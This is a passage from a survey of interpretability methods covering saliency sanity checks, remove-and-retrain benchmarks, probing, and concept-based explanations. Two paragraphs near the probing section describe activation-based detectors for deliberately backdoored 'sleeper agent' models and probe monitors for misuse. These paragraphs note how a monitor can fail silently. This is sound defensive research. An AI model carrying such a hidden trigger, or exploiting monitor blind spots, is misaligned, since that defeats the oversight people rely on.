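If a map of important pixels depends on what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea for two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned any real connection between images and labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

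Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, but Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, did not. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Anyone judging by eye would have missed that the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

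Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task had distorted the first test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights it may be correct for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones. The evidence consists largely of example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues distrusted, but Yona and Greenfeld knew which object a correct map had to show.

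Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to how these checks are scored. Two maps of pure noise barely resemble each other, so a method that produced only noise would pass with an excellent score, and gradients are often noisy. They also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If a pixel has no effect on the output of a network's lower layers, no change to the layers above can make the final output depend on it, so the map should be blank there before and after.

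The ranking reversed when they covered parts of the image instead of randomising the network. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network, beat plain gradients and integrated gradients by a wide margin. Several of the researchers had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument about noise does not depend on that result.

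Neither reply disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. A method whose maps never changed on any task would deserve rejection. But passing is weak evidence, and the amount of change is not a sound basis for ranking methods.

### Removing pixels and retraining

The other obvious test is to remove the pixels that a method ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall just because the network wasn't trained on pictures full of blanked-out pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures dropped from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining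 pixels still contained most of the useful information.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks after each removal. For 18 ways of scoring pixels and three image collections, they removed the top-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels and trained five networks on each altered collection. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backprop hurt accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. For two other methods, removing the top-ranked pixels hurt accuracy far more than random removal. Both methods score each pixel on many noisy copies of the image. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes their variance.

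Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one whose behaviour the scores describe. This is a serious limitation, because a method can describe the original network accurately and still do badly on the benchmark. Suppose a network relies entirely on a bird's beak and a saliency map correctly highlights it. Once the beak is removed from every image, the retrained network can learn to use the feathers instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct map scores poorly. The benchmark measures whether the highlighted pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks.

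High scores are also suspect. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring the maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. The likely reason is that blurring changes the shape of the region removed. On pictures of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was blanked out, but only 28% after the same area was blanked out as a single random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on a network. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' lead may come from the shape of the regions they remove.

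### What practitioners do when the scores conflict

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all accepted that score sizes are not comparable between methods, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction.

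The team then compared six methods on four datasets. One network uses seven facts about a defendant to predict whether they will reoffend. For this network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored regions and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

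Conflicting scores do not show that any method has failed, as the "not good" example demonstrates. But when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. This suggests that few practitioners in this position choose the method that fits the question.

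*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are right and treats agreement as a setting that developers can adjust. This would spare users some confusion, but it changes the model to suit the methods, and two methods can agree without either measuring what the user wants to know.

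### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The problem persists with newer models. Biologists use neural networks to predict where transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, attach to DNA, and then use attribution to find the short stretch of DNA responsible. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) presented a large comparison at ICML in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. They had a language model extract details from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics and found that 86% used just one method, nearly half checked the results by eye, and under 3% tested them in a laboratory.

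They then applied five methods to three networks and five transcription factors. Average rank correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.021 to 0.373. The methods agreed more on the most important positions. The best pair had an average overlap of 0.494 (shared positions divided by all positions on either list), or about 13 shared positions in two lists of 20. No method was consistently the most faithful when they removed or restored the top-ranked positions.

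They also compared the scores with attachment sites that biologists had confirmed by experiment. For one protein with a long, distinctive site, every method usually found at least half of it. For two proteins that attach in regions with an unusual chemical composition, nearly all the highlighted stretches missed the site. These misses are a serious warning for biologists, but they don't show that the attributions misdescribed the networks. A network can predict well from the composition of the whole region, in which case a faithful attribution would highlight the surroundings instead of the site. The comparison tests the network and the method together, so either could cause a miss.

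Work on large language models suggests the same conclusion, though much of it comes from people introducing their own methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its method with others on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Every rival method did much worse on film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, while the new method still did far better than the others. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies four measures of faithfulness to six models but uses only seven prompts, too few to support firm conclusions.

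*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) addresses a flaw in the measures. Some methods give high scores to many words and others to few, so a test may compare outputs after removing very different amounts of text. Even when the amount removed was held equal, the results depended on the test. Some methods found a few words that were enough to preserve the output, while others found a broad set of words whose removal destroyed it. Being enough to produce an output differs from being needed for it. In "not good", for example, removing either word ends the negative score, but neither word alone is enough to produce it.

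Researchers have also begun to attribute outputs to features in the circuit researchers' sense. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores the features of a sparse autoencoder, then changes those features inside the model and measures the effects. In a setting where SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient score coincide, the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was only 0.24 for the size of the effects and 0.03 for their direction. The correlations may be low partly because the scores described one position in the text while the changes affected every position.

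One response is to build the model so that removing a word has a clear meaning. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), at the company Guide Labs, trained a language model of about 8 billion parameters to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a normal input for it. This removes the main objection to occlusion tests without retraining. Researchers must still choose between occlusion and Shapley values, because the two methods give "good" different scores in the toy network, where a missing word is also a normal input.

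## Probing: finding what information a layer holds

Attribution scores describe one prediction at a time, so they can't show what a network has learned in general, such as whether a language model can tell nouns from verbs even though nobody taught it grammar. Probes test this directly by checking whether a layer's activations are enough to pick out the nouns.

Probing appeals to researchers mainly because it produces a score. They choose a property in advance, label examples of it, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks convincing, as people had to with saliency maps. Another team can repeat the measurement, compare it across layers and models, and find that the probe fails.

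### How researchers train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took image classifiers and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict what the image showed:

prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and constants, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Training the probe leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the probe cannot change what it measures. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

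In ResNet-50, a large image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily with depth and reached 31% near the output. Later layers cannot add information about the image, because each layer computes its activations from the layer before. Alain and Bengio attributed the drop in error to later layers putting the information into a more convenient form. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion beside a page of computer code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

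Their results also showed that a probe can do well on a layer that has learned nothing. In a small network for classifying handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

Researchers in computational linguistics independently introduced similar probes in the same year. By 2019 they had probed language models for parts of speech, verb tense, sentence length and the grammatical relations between words, and the probes were often highly accurate.

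In the toy sentiment network, a linear probe for "not" classifies all four possible texts correctly by checking whether h3 is above 0.5. No held-out set is needed because there are no other inputs. A probe given only h1 and h2 can classify at most three of the four correctly. Both units are 0 for the text "not" and for the text with neither word, so any probe, however complex, must give those two texts the same label.

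### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough training data might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model has learned. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that recognises the word "walk" and memorises that it is a verb. Such a probe would score well without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

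Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

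They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 tags. The results for its first layer that takes context into account were as follows:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learns nonsense almost as well as grammar, and it gains only 0.1 points on the real task. Hewitt and Liang did not conclude that probes should always be linear. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%, which suggests that ELMo stores some of this information in a form the simpler probe can't extract.

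Selectivity also complicated comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to identify there. Hewitt and Liang suggested treating a probe's accuracy as the result of both the representation and the probe's own ability to learn, not as a direct measurement of the representation.

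Low selectivity weakens the evidence from a probe, but it doesn't show that the information is missing. In the toy network, a linear probe on the three units can fit any yes/no labeling of the four texts, so its accuracy on random labels is also 100% and its selectivity is zero. Yet h3 exactly copies the input for "not". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar conflict in a real model. Its method, which prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags and looked less selective than rival probes, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be recovered from the activations. If the activations identify each word, a probe can use them to look up the word's random tag.

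### Is the most accurate probe the best one?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole idea of holding probes back. If the goal is to find out how much information the activations R hold about a property T, the quantity to estimate is their mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. An imperfect probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so it underestimates the information. The most accurate probe, however complex, therefore gives the best estimate. Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between a representation that encodes grammar and a probe that has learned the task a "false dichotomy". They also asked why researchers should penalise memorisation, since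 learning a language involves memorising words.

If the four texts in the toy network are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether "not" is present. The three hidden units together remove all of it, while h1 and h2 alone remove half a bit.

The same mathematics led Pimentel and colleagues to doubt that probing makes sense at all. A model such as BERT, a transformer from 2018, almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences. In principle, someone could recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something only about the language, not the model.

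Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate of information in only five of eleven languages. In theory BERT can't hold less information than fastText, so the shortfalls must come from the difficulty of extracting it with limited data. The researchers concluded that the field should define ease of extraction rigorously, though they did not try to do so themselves. Their argument is correct about mutual information, but people usually train a probe to learn whether a model has organised its input in a useful way, rather than whether it has preserved it. Alain and Bengio drew this distinction with the lion.

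A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed a measure that takes this effort into account. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, retraining on everything sent so far before each new block. The total length of the message is

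L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on blocks 1 to i. If the activations are well organised for the task, the probe learns from few examples and the message is short.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, which holds word representations without context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was still far greater. Of the ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight had higher accuracy for the random tags, but none had a shorter description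 length for them.

Description length can also distinguish between tasks in the toy network when accuracy cannot. A linear probe needs only one unit to detect "not", but all three to detect whether exactly one of the two words is present. Both probes are 100% accurate, though the first is simpler.

Later in 2020 the dispute over controls narrowed. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that Hewitt and Liang's randomised labels and the control that Pimentel and colleagues preferred, which alters the activations, are equivalent as long as the control is random. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, because researchers can game either one alone. These refinements better measure what a probe can extract, and how easily, but they don't show whether the rest of the network extracts it too.

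### Information that is present but not used

Setting h3 to 0 in the toy network changes none of the four outputs, because s = h1 − h2 does not include h3. The perfect probe therefore shows that the layer holds information about "not". It does not show that the output depends on the unit the probe read.

Adding "not" to "good" changes the output from 1 to −1 through h1 and h2, so it would be just as wrong to conclude from the deletion that the network ignores negation. The unit h3 is a spare copy. Barez and colleagues warn that a large model's behaviour may also survive the removal of some information, because the model holds that information elsewhere or can reach the answer another way.

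Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for unused information in real networks. They trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose the answer. Probes could still recover tense from the activations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but for one type of model, probes reached 82.8% when the model had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

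Much of this information came from the pretrained word representations the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, accuracy for the same type of model fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense varied in the training data. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on the first letter of each of two strings, and inserted the letter c into half the strings at random. Probes detected the c well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, perhaps because they had less room for it.

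These experiments undermine a common inference, that a model relies on a property if a probe can predict it accurately. The models may still have used tense in the ordinary task, since a property that is useless in one dataset can be useful in another.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. The procedure trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the directions the probe relies on, and trains another probe on what is left. It repeats these steps until a new probe can do hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

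Damaging activations in any way may harm a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They did this at BERT's final layer and measured how often the model predicted the right word, which was about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removing the property (%) | Word prediction after removing random directions (%) |
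|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase far more often than the 59% achieved by guessing, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model. Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result refutes the idea that a model must use whatever a probe can read.

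That result is also narrower than it looks, because BERT could see the words it was predicting in this experiment and may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. With the words hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions.

In the toy network, the full procedure gives a different result from deleting h3. With the type of linear probe Elazar and colleagues used, the first round removes exactly h3, and no output changes. A new probe can still get three of the four texts right from h1 and h2, so the procedure continues. The second round removes the difference between h1 and h2, which is the network's output, and every text then scores 0.

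The procedure correctly detects that the network uses negation, but it also removes too much. Even "good" without "not" loses its score of 1, because positive sentiment and the absence of "not" tend to occur together in the four texts. As a second control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct value of the property back to the model, retrained the part after the intervention and checked whether performance recovered. The toy network would fail this check because its output is a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the remaining activations and n can reproduce the original four scores.

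*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two newer, more precise ways to remove information. In two of three cases, removing random directions affected the model more than the original procedure did, so those tests gave no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either newer method, and performance also recovered better when the researchers restored the correct information. Conclusions based on the original procedure are therefore worth rechecking.

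### How researchers judge probes now

Barez and colleagues treat probing mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. They recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest adequate probe, repeating the experiment with different random seeds and data splits, and using an intervention to test any claim that the model uses the information. They also warn against concluding from low accuracy that information is absent, because the probe may be too weak to find it. In the toy network, a reader can rule out that the probe missed information in h1 and h2 by looking at the table of activations, but nobody can do that for a large model.

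Researchers also adapt the controls to new questions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position.

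Prediction may be enough for a monitor, which watches a model in use and raises an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave badly only when a trigger appeared. They built it from activations on simple pairs of exchanges, such as one in which the assistant answers yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and one in which it answers no. The detector separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly, although its examples had included neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The researchers didn't need to know whether the model used the direction that the detector measured. However, the fault in these models was deliberately implanted and left a very strong signal, so a fault that arises by itself might be harder to detect.

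Developers judge such probes by how many cases they get right, how soon they raise the alarm and how much they cost to run. Probes are cheap to run because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes for detecting misuse of Google's Gemini that outperform language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, though the error bars were wide. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), however, describes probes used alone as generally less accurate than language-model classifiers. Both papers support using a probe as a first filter. A probe can also score every token, so it can raise the alarm while the model is still writing.

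None of these standards requires the model to use the information the probe reads, but whether it does can still matter to a monitor's owner. An engineer could delete h3 from the toy network to save computation without changing any of the four outputs. A monitor that detected "not" by reading h3 would then stop working, and no test of the network's outputs would reveal the failure.

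## Concept-based methods: explaining in terms people already use

A radiologist might want to know why a model graded a patient's arthritis as severe. A saliency map could highlight the pixels around the knee joint, but it would not show whether the model had detected a bone spur or a narrowed joint. A list of the units involved would help even less. Supporters of concept-based methods argue that an explanation should use terms like "bone spur", because the radiologist can't check it, dispute it or act on it until someone has translated the pixels and neurons into such terms. In their view, a description of the network that nobody can put into words explains nothing, however accurate it is.

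Readers who have to translate a saliency map into concepts themselves can get it wrong without noticing. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" at the bottom. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out how much each network relied on the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps for these networks and judged whether the photograph or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident roughly as often when wrong as when right.

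### Matching units to labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for units that already correspond to familiar concepts. They assembled a large set of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the regions labelled with each concept:

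IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

If the IoU (intersection over union) was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. This is a low bar, but they found that the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

They also tested whether single units match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. They rotated the 256 activations of one layer at random, which turned each unit into a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

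A good match, like a successful probe, does not show that the output depends on the unit. If we compute IoU over texts instead of image regions, the unused unit h3 in the toy sentiment network gets a perfect 1 for the concept "not", because it is active for exactly the texts that contain that word. The unit h2, which is active only for "not good", gets 0.5.

### TCAV: measuring sensitivity to a concept

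TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, does take the output into account. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. A linear probe then learns to tell the two sets apart from one layer's activations, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of a class k to the concept, for an input x, is the directional derivative

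S(x) = ∇hₖ(a) · v

where a is the layer's activations for x and hₖ is the output for class k as a function of those activations. It measures how fast the output changes as the activations move a small step towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which S is positive. If the score of "striped" for zebras is 0.8, a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra output for 80% of zebra photographs.

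Even a meaningless set of photographs produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. In one layer, they discarded a high score for "dotted" in zebras because it failed this test.

In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched how much the networks relied on the photograph. The method also helped explain an error made by the model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and the TCAV score for mild cases was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease.

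### Two answers about negation in the toy network

To test the toy network for negation, take the two texts with "not" as examples and the two without it as counterexamples. Since s = h1 − h2, the gradient of the output with respect to (h1, h2, h3) is (1, −1, 0) for every text. Two common ways of fitting the concept's direction give different results:

| Fit | Direction | Sensitivity of s |
|---|---|---|
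| Maximum margin | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Difference of means | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) | −1 |

A maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here these are the text "not" and the text with neither word, which differ only in h3. For the other fit, the average activations are (0, 0.5, 1) with "not" and (0.5, 0, 0) without it, and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction. (Scaling it to length 1 changes the −1 to about −0.82.)

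One analyst would therefore report that the output is not sensitive to negation, and another that negation lowers it. If the class is negative sentiment, with output −s, the TCAV score is 0 with the first fit and 1 with the second. Both directions separate the texts perfectly, so analysts can't use accuracy to choose between them. They can't use the significance test either, because it varies the random examples but keeps the fitting method the same.

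The maximum-margin fit finds the spare copy of "not" in h3, where the word is clearest to read. The difference of means also includes the changes in h1 and h2 that go with "not". Its −1 matches the Shapley value of "not", which is the word's average effect, so it better answers whether negation matters to the network, at least with these balanced examples.

Researchers use both kinds of fit. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine, a margin-based classifier, while a later version for images uses the difference of means. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes a similar divergence in image networks, where classifiers pick up signals unrelated to the concept because these help separate the examples. Perfect separation is also common. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), the examples were perfectly separable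 for all 148 concepts tested because each layer had far more activations than there were examples. When separation is perfect, many different directions fit the examples equally well.

### Explanations that change with the examples

The choice of examples matters as much as the fit, because different pairs of texts can correctly give different sensitivities. If the only example of negation is "not" and the only counterexample is the empty text, both fits give the toy network a sensitivity of 0. If the example is "not good" and the counterexample is "good", the direction is (−1, 1, 1) and the sensitivity is −2.

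Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) by explaining one scene classifier with two sets of labelled images. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the set. It named one unit a pool-table detector using one set and a horse detector using the other. They also used each set to fit TCAV directions for 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet most of the directions identified their concept well within their own set. For comparison, the two rival directions in the toy network have a similarity of 0.82.

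Their remedy is to choose examples that resemble the model's training data, though they admit that few suitable datasets exist. An explanation would still depend on its examples, but its users would at least know which kind of input it applies to.

An explanation can also use too many concepts, even if each one is familiar. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to find concepts in images and predict the model's output. People recognised 72% of the concepts present when the explanation used 8 concepts and 57% when it used 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts, but some existing methods use hundreds.

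### Building the concepts into the network

TCAV looks for concepts in a network that nobody trained to use them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained networks in two parts. The first part, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from that list alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Their main test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The first part of each bottleneck model estimated ten clinical properties, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, and the second graded the arthritis from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 for the best bottleneck models and 0.441 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species, where the best bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong and the ordinary network 17.5%.

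The design also lets an expert correct a concept and see how the answer changes. If the model reports a bone spur that is really a flaw in the image, a radiologist can set that value to zero and let the second part grade the knee again. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues made these corrections by replacing the model's estimates with values that radiologists had already recorded in the dataset, so the experiment shows what accurate corrections could achieve but did not test how well doctors would do with the system.

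Correcting the concepts helped only if the model had learned them properly. In a version trained mainly to get the grade right, the corrections made the grades slightly less accurate.

### Extra information in the bottleneck

Since the second part sees nothing except the concepts, the explanation seems to be faithful by design. But concept values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and their decimals can carry other information. Suppose someone rebuilds the toy network around a single concept, "negated":

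| Text | Value of "negated" | Rounded | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| "not good" | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

The rounded concept is right every time, and so is the output. But the second part uses the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 to determine whether "good" is present, while a reader would take 0.9 to mean that the text is almost certainly negated. If the four texts are equally likely, knowing whether "not" is present gives 0.5 bits of information about the output. The concept's value gives all 1.5 bits, and researchers call the extra bit leakage.

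*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even when nothing in training rewards it. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained the first part of a model to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they should have been useless for any other task. Yet a second part, trained afterwards on the predicted probabilities, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. A 7 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 3 does, and the probabilities preserve such differences. Leakage also persisted when the researchers added unlabelled slots for missing concepts, and when they made the concept values uncorrelated.

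Rounding the values to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true ones do, and found almost no leakage in rounded models. In other models, this measure predicted fairly well how poorly corrections worked. But rounding can make a model much less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the example above, the second part could no longer distinguish "good" from the empty text.

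A low leakage score does not guarantee that a model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that one design scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The toy network's unused h3 would also score zero.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On the bird photographs, with only 22 concepts labelled, a model without leakage was 48% accurate. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73%, predicted the concepts about as well, and responded better to corrections. These results depended on training it to give the right answer even after someone had corrected all its concepts. The two models also put their largest weights on mostly the same concepts.

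This is good evidence that leakage need not interfere with corrections, but weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally well explained. That model must have been right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the other was wrong, and the named concepts probably don't account for most of those successes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more while making more mistakes. A partial explanation may be good enough for identifying birds, but Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies and learns to encode signs of spread to other organs in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

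### Concepts that nobody has named

A network may also rely on a property for which people have no word. Network Dissection would give a low score to a unit that detects such a property, just as it does when a familiar concept is missing from the labelled images. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. TCAV needs examples, which users can collect only for properties they have already noticed. This problem is likely to be worst where a network outperforms experts, since it may do so by using something they have overlooked.

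Leakage can help here. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if a model's decimal concept values predict the answer better than yes/no values do, the list probably needs changing, and an expert may be able to work out what to add. People can also coin new words, as doctors once did for bone spurs. It is therefore reasonable to ask for an explanation in words, but not to limit explanations to the words people already have. Circuit researchers often work in the opposite order, learning a dictionary of features without labels and naming the features afterwards.

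*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids a fixed list of concepts by having an existing AI model describe each image in several captions. A separate classifier then predicts the answer from those captions. The captions can mention anything that has a name, but they leave out whatever the captioning model can't put into words.

### Language models with built-in concepts

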